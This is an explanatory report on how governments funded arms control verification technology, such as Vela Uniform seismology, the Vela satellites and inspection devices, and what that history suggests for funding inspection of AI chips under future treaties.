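# State-funded verification technology for arms control and its lessons for funding AI inspection

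## Who pays for arms control verification, and why private buyers do not

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test or deploy. Verification is how one party judges whether another is keeping the agreement. Since the late 1950s, governments have paid for verification equipment, including seismometers to detect underground nuclear tests, satellites, air samplers, and detectors meant to confirm that a container holds a warhead without revealing the warhead's design.

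Anyone who wants states to agree on limits for artificial intelligence (AI) has to explain how they would check compliance, so Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied the nuclear case. Nuclear arms control offers more than fifty years of international monitoring and over a dozen agreements with verification requirements, while Baker finds only two major ones in the rest of post-war arms control. Baker concludes that checks on large-scale AI training could become manageable if someone first develops ways to inspect AI chips at an acceptable cost and without exposing secrets. Governments nearly always developed the equivalent tools for nuclear verification.

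### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting measurements, and verification means judging compliance from them. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 guide for the US Congress, divides the process into five parts. The treaty text sets out what the parties may do. Monitoring systems collect data, and analysts sort the data and compare them with other information. Officials then evaluate whether the result shows compliance. If it does not, their government chooses a response, ranging from raising the matter privately to leaving the treaty.

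The Congressional Research Service treats the evaluation of verification data as essentially political, since the data nearly always leave some doubt. The United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" when it was confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. This standard is less demanding than catching every violation. It also makes the sensitivity required of a device depend on what politicians decide is significant, which they may still be debating while engineers are at work.

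States collect the data in two ways. National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, which it uses without the other side's help. The treaties of the 1970s did not define the term, though they defined far more obscure ones in detail, as Krass observed in a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Cooperative measures are monitoring that the inspected state agrees to and takes part in, such as data exchanges, tags on missiles and shared sensor stations. The most intrusive of these is on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a place that the treaty covers, but it can be routine. In the first eleven months of New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, US teams carried out 16 inspections in Russia and Russian teams 17 in the United States, and the two governments exchanged over 1,700 notifications.

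The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States and Russia would run their satellites and radars with or without a treaty, because these supply basic intelligence. Inspections and other cooperative measures operate only under a treaty. A government can therefore justify paying for a reconnaissance satellite on several grounds, but the treaty is its only reason to pay for a device for inspectors.

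### Why private buyers stay away

Verification technology has no shortage of private sellers. *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on technical questions, reports that in 1990 the US Department of Energy's national laboratories did nearly all of that department's research on cooperative verification, with some subcontracting to firms. The laboratories shared the Pentagon's part of the research with a handful of defence contractors. All of these firms were selling to a government. A treaty between two powers creates only two possible customers, and each may insist on building its own equipment.

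Demand is also unpredictable, because it depends on arms control agreements. For decades the Soviet Union refused extensive inspections on its territory, and US agencies sponsored little outside research on the equipment because they saw no prospect of using it. The Soviet Union then accepted on-site inspection in agreements of 1986 and 1987. The budget of the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon office that paid for inspection technology, rose from about $35 million in fiscal year 1990 to about $107 million in 1991, with a proposed cut to $83 million for 1992 (all in nominal dollars). A company would have had to invest through decades of low demand to be ready for this increase, which might never have come. For example, the United States and Russia signed START II in 1993 but abandoned it in 2002 without bringing it into force.

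Verification is also hard to charge for. It produces assurance, which is much like a public good because one state can benefit without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude states that have not paid. If the risk of detection deters a government from testing a bomb, all of its neighbours are safer, including those that contributed nothing. The Office of Technology Assessment expected future agreements to include many states that had no satellites but would still want to know that others were complying.

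The free-rider argument has limits. Measurements themselves can stay secret, and a state with good satellites often keeps the pictures to itself. A large power may also gain enough from its own security to pay the whole bill and let others benefit, which is roughly what the United States did in several of the programmes described later. Free riding explains why a firm cannot collect from all the beneficiaries, but not how much a particular government will spend.

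Philanthropy has filled some of the gap, but not reliably. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency paid for academic research in the 1960s, and private foundations took over part of that funding as the agency's budget shrank. By 1991 the foundations' support had fallen too.

### What a treaty instrument has to do

When a hospital buys a radiation detector, everyone there wants it to read correctly, but a treaty instrument may be used in a facility whose operator would benefit from a wrong reading. Its designers have to assume that the operator will shield the source, swap the object or tamper with the electronics. The Defense Nuclear Agency's work for the planned Chemical Weapons Convention in fiscal year 1990 therefore included an evaluation of cheating scenarios, along with sampling methods and trial inspections.

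Both sides also have to trust the device. The host worries that it will pick up more than the treaty permits, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it. Before US inspectors could use a neutron detector at former Soviet missile sites, both the Soviet Union and the US authorities that control exports of sensitive technology had to approve it. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the specifications of such devices often require long negotiations of their own. These negotiations can fail. From 1996 to 2002, the Trilateral Initiative brought together the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that inspects civil nuclear material, to work on checking surplus weapons material. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that they left several questions unresolved, including how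 to authenticate the equipment, and also cites a loss of political momentum.

Finally, a government must be able to show the evidence to others. Intelligence gathering often works because the target does not know the source or the method, so a government that uses it to accuse another may be unable to say how it knows. With inspection, the parties agree beforehand on the information, the instruments and the conditions of use. But US negotiators counted whatever Soviet inspectors might learn about American forces as a drawback of an inspection regime, and the sites open to inspection had to spend money on protecting their secrets.

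### Three things that "no market" can mean

Some treaty functions have no other use. The clearest example is the information barrier, a combination of hardware and procedures that turns a secret measurement into a yes-or-no answer and releases nothing else. The partners in the Trilateral Initiative developed one so that inspectors could confirm key properties of weapons material without seeing classified data. An ordinary laboratory buying a detector would want the full reading and would consider a device that withheld it defective. Governments therefore have to pay for all of the development, from the first experiment onwards.

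In other cases the parts sell well and only the treaty function lacks a private buyer. The Defense Nuclear Agency spent about $17 million on the START missile treaty in fiscal year 1990, covering radiography and the borescopes and videoscopes used to look into containers. Industry already used such tools to inspect engines and welds. The government had to pay to adapt and test them and to work out procedures that a foreign government would accept, but it did not have to create the underlying technology. AI chips are similar, since companies buy them in great numbers for their own reasons, but a way to prove to a foreign state how they are running would have to be added.

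In a third case, a government buys a system for intelligence and also uses it to verify treaties. There is no private market here either, and the verification budget may show almost none of the system's cost. The Office of Technology Assessment asked whether any share of that cost should count as a monitoring cost, and how to determine that share. It had no answer, and without one it saw no way to compare another dollar spent on satellites with another dollar spent on inspections. Satellite monitoring can therefore look nearly free even when it costs more than inspections.

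### The signals of a nuclear explosion

Much of the equipment in the following sections detects nuclear tests through a few physical signals. A nuclear explosion sends seismic waves through the ground, infrasound (sound too low for people to hear) through the air, and sound waves over long distances through the ocean. In the open atmosphere, it gives off a flash of light with two peaks that satellite sensors can recognise. It also creates radioactive dust and gases, including forms of xenon.

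The signals that reach a sensor depend on where the explosion takes place. Rock hides the flash of an underground test and may trap the dust, so seismic waves usually arrive first, and some gas may leak out later. Earthquakes also make seismic waves, so detecting the waves is not enough to identify an explosion. Telling explosions from earthquakes is called discrimination. Radioactive traces can show that an explosion was nuclear.

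An explosion's size, or yield, is measured in kilotons. One kiloton is by convention 4.184 × 10¹² joules, about the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of roughly 15 kilotons.

### The treaties and their present state

| Agreement | Subject | Signed / in force | Main monitoring | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | 1963 / 1963 | National technical means | In force |
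| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons to further states | 1968 / 1970 | IAEA inspections | In force |
| ABM Treaty and SALT I | Missile defences; launchers for long-range missiles | 1972 / 1972 | National technical means | SALT I lapsed in 1977; the US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | 1974 / 1990 | National technical means, on-site measurement | In force |
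| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1987 / 1988 | Inspections, national technical means | Ended in 2019 |
| START I | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | 1991 / 1994 | Inspections, data exchange, national technical means | Expired in 2009 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All nuclear explosions | 1996 / not in force | International sensor network; inspections only after entry into force | Nine required ratifications missing |
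| New START | Deployed long-range nuclear forces | 2010 / 2011 | Inspections, data exchange, national technical means | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. The comprehensive ban of 1996 would cover underground tests too. According to a July 2026 fact sheet from the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna body preparing for the treaty's entry into force, 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it. But it can enter into force only with ratifications from all 44 states it names, and ratifications are missing from nine of them, including China, Russia and the United States.

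Nothing has replaced New START. Moscow offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but Washington replied that it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). On 19 November 2026, the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that their statement contains no steps towards limiting arsenals. It also gives no time frame, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov's view that the conditions for formal disarmament talks did not yet exist.

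The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* points out that Washington and Moscow still carry out risk-reduction measures they negotiated during the Cold War, including advance notice of certain missile launches. Research on verification also continues without a treaty that would use it. Mayhew and colleagues expect a United Nations expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament to begin work in 2027. If public funders are paying for verification equipment at all, they are again doing so without knowing when it will be used.

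### How to count the cost

Verification spending goes to research, capital and operation. Research spending covers finding a method and building prototypes. Capital spending covers buying and installing the finished equipment. Operating spending covers the annual costs of staff, repairs, data links and inspectors' travel. The low price of a prototype is a poor guide to the price of a network that has to run for decades. Inspected sites also bear costs when they interrupt work or cover sensitive equipment, and these costs rarely appear in a verification budget.

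The Department of Energy spent about $130 million on verification technology in fiscal year 1990, with about $75 million going to monitoring nuclear tests and $55 million to every other kind of agreement. The total depends on choices about what to include. It contains $15.3 million for analysis and management because the Office of Technology Assessment assigned half of two larger budgets to verification, a split it called arbitrary.

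Inflation also makes these sums hard to compare. A sum given with only a year is in money of the day, the amount spent at the time. A sum in constant prices has been converted to the price level of one stated year, by multiplying it by that year's price index and dividing by the index for the year of spending. The CTBTO's annual budget in 2026 is also about $130 million, but US consumer prices rose about 2.4-fold between 1990 and 2024, so the Department of Energy's $130 million comes to roughly $310 million in 2024 prices. That money went mainly to research, whereas the CTBTO has a worldwide network to run. Consumer prices are only a rough guide here, since physicists' wages and electronics prices have not moved in line with grocery prices.

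## Seismic detection of underground tests: Vela Uniform from 1959

Vela Uniform was a US research programme on detecting underground nuclear explosions. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began it in 1959 and funded such work until 1996. The programme followed a diplomatic setback. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War agreed on a network of stations to police a test ban. By January 1959, the US government had concluded that the network would perform much worse than the scientists had expected.

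### The Conference of Experts

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to work out how to monitor a test ban before diplomats negotiated one. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied that technical experts could not solve a political problem, but in May 1958 he agreed to a meeting of experts. The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July, with delegates from four Western and four Eastern countries.

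The delegates had little trouble working out how to detect explosions in the air or the ocean. Deeply buried explosions were harder because the delegates had to rely on seismic waves alone, and they had records of only one such nuclear test. This was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion that the United States had set off in Nevada in September 1957. The rest of their data came from earthquakes and chemical explosions.

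They accepted only one method of telling explosions from earthquakes, known as first motion. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which pushes the ground towards some stations and pulls it away from others, where it first moves down. A clear downward first movement at any station therefore rules out an explosion. But the method needs many stations and a signal well above the background noise. Western delegates also worried that a host country could disguise an explosion as an earthquake by switching a few wires so that upward movements were recorded as downward ones.

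The size of the network depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes three competing proposals. The Soviet delegation suggested 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships.

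Penney expected his network to identify 90% of the earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which estimates put at 20 to 100 a year. At each site they would have to search 40 to 80 square miles (about 100 to 200 square kilometres), according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, because the instruments could not locate the event more precisely.

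In August both sides endorsed a system based on Penney's plan but did not settle who could order an inspection. Western governments wanted every suspicious unidentified event to lead to an inspection. The Soviet Union wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with each member holding a veto.

### Why the agreement came apart

In October 1958 the United States conducted the Hardtack II tests, several of them underground. American seismologists concluded from the records that an explosion of a given yield made weaker seismic waves than they had assumed. Because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, this meant that a test of that yield would resemble many more earthquakes than they had thought.

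In January 1959 US diplomats told their Soviet counterparts that the Geneva network would identify 90% of events only at about 20 kilotons, rather than at five. Carl Romney, a seismologist working for the US Air Force, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. The experts in Geneva had estimated 20 to 100.

The Soviet government refused for months to consider the new data, then sent scientists to a second technical meeting in November 1959. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found from the transcripts that the scientists divided strictly by nationality. They even disagreed about how to average the readings for a single explosion. The Soviet delegation left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where a layer deep in the Earth weakens the waves. The Americans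 kept them and accused the Soviets of discarding valid data. For Blanca, one of the largest of the underground explosions, the Soviet average was magnitude 5.1 and the American average was 4.8.

These choices led to very different estimates of the monitoring problem. The American formula gave a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.65, and about 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least that large. The Soviet formula gave a magnitude of 4.2, and the Soviet delegation's final report put the number of earthquakes at 3,000. Barth found no evidence in the official records that either delegation disbelieved its own arguments. Scientists had so few explosions to study that both estimates could be defended, even though they differed by a factor of eight.

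The other setback was theoretical work by Albert Latter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force. They proposed that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is too low to do this, so the rock springs back and the wave is much weaker. Latter calculated that the signal could fall by a factor of up to 300, so that a 300-kiloton explosion might look like one of about a kiloton.

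Latter opposed a test ban, but the physicist Hans Bethe, who supported one, helped him present the theory. Soviet scientists at first argued that a cavity would make no difference or might even strengthen the signal. According to Richards and Zavales, they later accepted the theory but said there was no proof that anyone could use it in practice. Barth says they dismissed it as speculation. The Soviet scientists also asked why a government that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

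### The Berkner panel and the choice of ARPA

Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, appointed a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to find ways of improving the Geneva network without adding manned posts. The Panel on Seismic Improvement, as it was formally named, met in January 1959 and recommended four approaches:

- analysing surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth, as well as the waves that pass through its interior;
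- placing unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions;
- increasing the number of seismometers at each control post from 10 to about 100;
- lowering seismometers into holes several thousand feet deep, away from noise at the surface.

The panel expected the equipment for an unmanned station to cost $10,000 to $30,000 in 1959, with about 35 stations for each control post. The equipment would therefore cost $350,000 to $1.05 million per post, excluding access roads, installation and maintenance. The panel also urged the United States to supply new instruments to the world's existing seismic stations within a year, on its own if necessary.

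In March the panel proposed a research budget of about $18 million a year, plus $12 million a year for two years to set off chemical and nuclear explosions for research. Richards and Zavales put national support for pure seismology in the United States before 1960 at only about $0.7 million a year.

The government then chose ARPA for the job, for reasons given in a history that ARPA later commissioned from the consultants Richard J. Barber Associates (1975). The Atomic Energy Commission made the bombs and had the most experience with tests, but some of its leaders bitterly opposed any limit on testing. ARPA answered to Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, who favoured the testing moratorium that had begun in late 1958. It also had experience of running work across several departments.

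The Secretary of Defense assigned the programme to ARPA on 2 September 1959, and the agency issued its first order a month later, nine months after the panel's first meeting. Emergency and reallocated funds paid for the first year. ARPA had a small staff and left contracting and detailed supervision to the armed services, which could be slow. Its director in 1960 found a six-month backlog across the agency's orders. White House officials told the agencies involved that Eisenhower wanted better detection, not just a study of its limits. The State Department wanted the research open so that Soviet scientists could see the results.

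### How seismologists detect, locate and identify an explosion

A seismometer records constant small ground movements caused by wind, ocean waves and traffic. To detect an event, an analyst or a computer looks for a burst of motion above this noise. The first burst to arrive is the P-wave, a pulse of compression that travels through rock much as sound travels through air. P-waves are strong up to about 1,000 kilometres from the source, weak between 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres, and strong again further out. Without stations inside the Soviet Union, the United States had to rely mainly on distant signals.

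Analysts must next work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. About ten earthquakes a day make waves as large as those from the Rainier test. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that no station more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away had detected Rainier. After protests, it cited a record from Alaska, 3,700 kilometres from the test. But that record contains many signals of similar size from the same day, so an analyst who did not know the time of the explosion could easily have missed its signal.

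Analysts locate the event from the times at which the P-wave reaches several stations. They assume a position, depth and starting time, calculate when the wave should have arrived at each station, and adjust the assumptions until the calculated times fit the recorded ones. To do this accurately, they need to know how fast waves travel through the rock along each path. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device called Gnome in a salt formation in New Mexico. Seismologists calculated a depth of about 130 kilometres, but the true depth was about 350 metres. Under the rules the Soviet Union had proposed, they would have classified Gnome as an earthquake because of its apparent depth, and the real site would have been outside the area open to inspectors. Corrections for local rock solve this problem, but analysts need events at known positions to calculate them.

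Magnitude measures the size of seismic waves on a logarithmic scale, after a correction for distance. One unit means a tenfold difference in ground motion. Analysts calculate the body-wave magnitude (mb) from the P-wave and can use it to estimate the yield of an explosion.

Take a magnitude of 4.75, the lower limit that the United States proposed in 1960 for a ban on larger underground tests. A relation published in 1981 for explosions in wet volcanic rock at the Nevada Test Site is:

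mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Here Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. Subtracting 3.92 from 4.75 leaves 0.83, and dividing by 0.81 gives 1.02. Ten to the power of 1.02 is about 10.6, so the yield is about 10.6 kilotons. Other formulas give quite different answers for the same magnitude:

| Formula | Relation | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet delegation, 1959 | 4.2 + 0.67 log Y | 6.7 kilotons |
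| US delegation, 1959 | 3.65 + log Y | 12.6 kilotons |
| Romney, about 1960 | 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | 18.8 kilotons |
| Nevada, published 1981 | 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | 10.6 kilotons |
| East Kazakhstan, published 1992 | 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 2.5 kilotons |

The 1959 comparison is approximate, because the delegations also disagreed about which magnitude scale to use. The last two rows differ because the rock around the explosion and along the waves' path affects the signal. A limit at magnitude 4.75 would therefore have allowed tests about four times larger in Nevada than in East Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union later built its main underground test site. The Soviet government accepted this limit in March 1960, before anyone had measured the difference.

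Analysts first check a seismic event's location and depth to decide whether it was an explosion. An event 100 kilometres down is deeper than any drill can reach, and one far out at sea can be checked against underwater sound. Richards and Zavales cite a 1983 study by Lynn Sykes and colleagues in which depth or a location at sea identified 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 and above as earthquakes.

For the remaining 10%, the analysts compared two kinds of wave. An explosion is a short push from a small volume of rock. An earthquake shears rock along a fault, usually over a larger area and a longer time, which produces much stronger surface waves. Seismologists calculate a surface-wave magnitude (Ms) from waves that take about 20 seconds per cycle and compare it with mb. An explosion has a lower Ms than an earthquake with the same mb.

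For example, Long Shot, a US nuclear explosion in the Aleutian Islands in 1965, had an Ms of 3.9. An earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1, which is 2.2 units higher and means surface waves about 160 times larger (10 to the power of 2.2). The gap was narrower in a 1971 study of Nevada, averaging 0.8 units, or a factor of about six, but the explosions and earthquakes still formed separate groups down to below mb 4. For small explosions, recording the surface waves was harder than telling the two groups apart.

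The Geneva network depended on first motion, which turned out to be an unreliable method. P-waves often emerge gradually from the noise, so analysts cannot tell whether the ground moved up or down first. The Berkner panel had already recommended surface waves in January 1959, but conservatively estimated that they would identify only 25% of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. Seismologists published stronger results from 1963 onwards, too late for the negotiations.

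### What Vela Uniform built

*Seismograph diplomacy* explains that seismic stations around the world in the 1950s used instruments that responded to different frequencies, which made their records hard to compare. With Vela money, the US Coast and Geodetic Survey supplied matching equipment for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network. The network grew to about 125 stations, mostly outside the United States, which recorded continuously on photographic paper. Six of them and a station in Sweden detected the first Soviet underground test on 11 October 1961.

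ARPA also paid for arrays, which are groups of seismometers whose recordings are combined. A wave from a distant event crosses the array at a predictable speed and reaches each instrument at a slightly different time. A computer shifts the recordings to line up the wave and adds them, so the signal grows faster than the noise. If the noise at every instrument were independent, ten times as many seismometers would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.2. The Berkner panel expected a factor of only 1.5 to 2.5, because instruments crowded into a square three kilometres wide would pick up some of the same noise.

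The first arrays in the United States followed the Geneva design. One at Fort Sill in Oklahoma could detect events of magnitude 4 more than 2,000 miles away, but at first it could not identify them reliably below the equivalent of about five kilotons. ARPA then tried a much bigger design with the Large Aperture Seismic Array in Montana, which was finished in 1965 and had 525 seismometers in 21 groups across about 200 kilometres. Norway and the United States agreed in 1968 to build a second large array, NORSAR, north of Oslo. It was about 100 kilometres across and much closer to the Soviet test sites.

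The programme also needed explosions of known size and position. The Soviet Union objected that the United States could use nuclear shots for research to develop weapons, and the two sides never agreed on safeguards, so ARPA at first used only chemical explosives. Both countries resumed nuclear testing in September 1961. Between 1963 and 1971 the United States carried out seven nuclear explosions for Vela Uniform:

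- Shoal (1963), about 12 kilotons in granite in Nevada, outside the main test site and in an area with natural earthquakes;
- Salmon (1964), 5.3 kilotons in a salt dome in Mississippi;
- Long Shot (1965), about 80 kilotons in the Aleutian Islands;
- Sterling (1966), 0.38 kilotons in the cavity that Salmon had left;
- Scroll (1968), Diamond Dust (1970) and Diamond Mine (1971), all at the Nevada Test Site.

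Seismologists compared the Salmon and Sterling explosions to test decoupling, and found that the cavity had reduced Sterling's signal by a factor of about 70. Latter was right that a cavity could hide much of an explosion, but the reduction was well below the factor of 300 that had alarmed negotiators. Making such a cavity was also difficult. In 1962 the programme planned one for a 100-ton explosion, expecting it to cost $3.2 million and take a year. By 1965, Richards and Zavales report, it had spent more than that without starting construction, although it had no need to keep the work secret. A government that wanted to cheat would also have to dispose of the excavated material and keep radioactive gas from leaking out. Sterling was a small explosion in salt, so it did not show how well decoupling would work for larger yields or in other rock.

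### What the research cost

The best figures are in the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). It puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, unadjusted for inflation, and names the arrays and the worldwide network as large expenses. At 2024 consumer prices this is roughly $2 billion, though the exact figure depends on how much the programme spent in each year. For 1970 to 1987 the National Research Council gives ARPA's annual budgets for seismic research and array development, in millions of dollars, also unadjusted:

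| Year | Budget | Year | Budget | Year | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 31 | 1976 | 12 | 1982 | 18 |
| 1971 | 20 | 1977 | 11 | 1983 | 18 |
| 1972 | 19 | 1978 | 9 | 1984 | 14 |
| 1973 | 12 | 1979 | 8 | 1985 | 14 |
| 1974 | 10 | 1980 | 11 | 1986 | 15 |
| 1975 | 9 | 1981 | 15 | 1987 | 16 |

These budgets add up to $262 million, which brings the total from 1959 to 1987 to $464 million in nominal dollars. They exclude the cost of running the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests. The nominal figures also understate how far support fell. In 2024 prices, the budget dropped from about $250 million in 1970 to $35 million in 1979. By 1987 it had doubled in nominal terms, but had risen only to about $44 million in 2024 prices.

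*Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961), a conference abstract about the programme, gives a much higher figure. It reports $10 million for the fiscal year that ended in June 1960 and spending at a rate of about $66 million a year in the next. Three years at that rate would have used nearly all of the $202 million. However, that rate comes from a year of rapid expansion, and the programme Bates described involved several other agencies and included test explosions and research on inspections, while the National Research Council counted only seismology.

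The ARPA history, which lists about $8 million for Vela in fiscal year 1960 and about $40 million added for 1961, helps to narrow the gap. If all of this went to seismology, about $154 million of the $202 million remained for the eight years to 1969. That is about $19 million a year, close to the $18 million that the Berkner panel had recommended. The other $26 million in Bates's $66 million figure may have been other agencies' spending or plans that did not go ahead, such as the postponed nuclear shots. No source gives the full annual breakdown, so this explanation is only probable. The $202 million is the safer figure for comparing programmes, because the $66 million was a short-lived peak with a wider scope.

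Estimates for the international network were even less reliable. In May 1960 a study for the Defense Department estimated that installing 21 control posts in the Soviet Union would cost $1 billion to $5 billion. The estimate included large airfields and hired icebreakers, and officials declared it invalid within weeks.

### Three inspections or seven

In 1960 the United States asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. By the end of 1962 it was asking for eight to ten, and Khrushchev was offering two or three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that by early 1963 the Soviet offer was three and the American request was seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that no seismologist had calculated either.

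By then, research had produced better records, which cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. US officials expected 10 to 15 of these to remain unidentified. In 1960 they had believed that inspecting 30% of unidentified events would be enough to deter cheating. For 10 to 15 events, that would mean three to five inspections, close to the Soviet offer. The comparison is not exact, because by August 1962 Washington was proposing to ban all underground tests, including those below 4.75. But Washington's figure of seven inspections did not follow from the 30% rule either.

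A compromise on the number of inspections might not have produced a treaty. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and about how many unmanned stations the Soviet Union would accept. A comprehensive ban seemed unlikely to win the necessary two-thirds majority in the US Senate. Romney told Congress in March 1963 that decoupling could weaken a signal by a factor of 200, and opponents could use such claims to argue that the Soviet Union would cheat. In July the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and agreed to ban the others. The Limited Test Ban Treaty does not mention verification, and the parties relied on national technical means.

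The American estimates were much too pessimistic. Romney had expected that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, the number was about zero by the early 1970s. They conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, even without the Geneva network. Their conclusion covers ordinary tests and leaves open what a determined government might hide by decoupling. The comprehensive ban came in 1996, more than three decades after the first negotiations failed.

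The US government kept funding the research after the negotiations failed because it also wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also made better monitoring one of their conditions for supporting the 1963 treaty, along with a large US underground test programme. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, which gave seismologists the data they had lacked in Geneva.

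### The benefit to earth science

Vela Uniform changed seismology well beyond test detection. Barth reports that the Defense Department increased government funding for seismology research more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. Before then, only a few dozen institutions worldwide practised seismology, and their paper records rarely circulated. Bates called the programme the largest study of the solid Earth under way in the United States. Until 1983, universities received about $6 million a year from ARPA's seismic budget, unadjusted for inflation.

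The standardized network recorded every sufficiently large earthquake, whether or not it mattered for arms control. Scientists could locate earthquakes more accurately and, for the first time, compare records from different continents made on matching instruments. In 1967 Lynn Sykes used such records to show how the sea floor slides along the faults that cut across mid-ocean ridges, which was important evidence for plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates. Sykes inferred the direction of sliding partly from the first motion of P-waves, the same measurement that had proved too unreliable for identifying small explosions. The method worked for him because he could choose larger earthquakes with clear signals, whereas a treaty monitor has to deal with whatever event occurs.

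## Satellites that watch for tests and weapons: Vela and CORONA

The United States relied heavily on satellites to monitor the atmosphere and outer space under the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. ARPA had begun this work in 1959 under the name Vela Hotel, alongside the seismic research of Vela Uniform. A separate, secret programme, CORONA, photographed Soviet territory from 1960 to 1972. The government funded CORONA to gather intelligence, but the missile treaties of the 1970s came to depend on satellite photographs.

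### Detectors for explosions in space

When the nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958, some American officials worried that tests might continue in secret. A panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky concluded that satellites could detect them. According to Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023), ARPA and the Atomic Energy Commission began separate studies, then merged their efforts later in 1959. The Los Alamos weapons laboratory designed the radiation detectors, and Sandia designed the electronics that processed their signals. According to U.S. Space Force's *Satellite Systems*, the Air Force ordered the spacecraft from a contractor on 24 November 1961. The Air Force launched the first pair less than two years later, on 16 October 1963, six days after the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect.

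In a vacuum, a nuclear explosion releases most of its energy as X-rays and also emits gamma rays and neutrons. X-rays and gamma rays travel at the speed of light, so they cover 100,000 kilometres in a third of a second. A neutron with an energy of one million electronvolts, which is typical of nuclear fission, takes about seven seconds to travel that far. A satellite at that distance should therefore record a sharp burst of X-rays and gamma rays, then neutrons arriving over several seconds.

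Natural radiation in space made detection difficult. The Sun emits charged particles and X-rays, and the Earth's magnetic field traps protons and electrons in the Van Allen belts. *The Vela satellite program for detection of high-altitude nuclear detonations* (Singer, 1965) described extra instruments on board that measured this background so that analysts could judge how it affected the detonation detectors.

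The satellites flew in pairs on opposite sides of the Earth. Conner (1977), in *Detection of Nuclear Explosions from Satellites and Space Physics Research*, put their altitude at about 112,000 kilometres, almost a third of the way to the Moon. From there each satellite could view nearly half of the Earth's surface and most of outer space. Its partner covered the small region hidden behind the Earth.

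Each of the first satellites weighed a little over 400 pounds (180 kilograms) and contained about 40,000 electronic components. Engineers designed them to last six months, but even the least successful worked for five years. Sandia had checked every payload it built and tested it repeatedly before launch. The Air Force launched six pairs, the last in April 1970, and turned off the final satellite in September 1984.

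### The double flash

These radiation detectors were of little use for explosions low in the atmosphere, because air absorbs X-rays within metres. The heated air becomes a fireball, which shines brightly for about a thousandth of a second. A shock wave then compresses the surrounding air and makes it opaque, which dims the fireball by hiding the hotter gas inside. As the shock wave expands and cools, the air becomes transparent again and the interior shines through in a longer pulse. Lightning and reflected sunlight do not normally produce these two peaks.

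The timing also gives an estimate of the yield. In *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1977), a US government manual, Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan give this relation for explosions in the lower atmosphere:

t = 0.0417 × W^0.44

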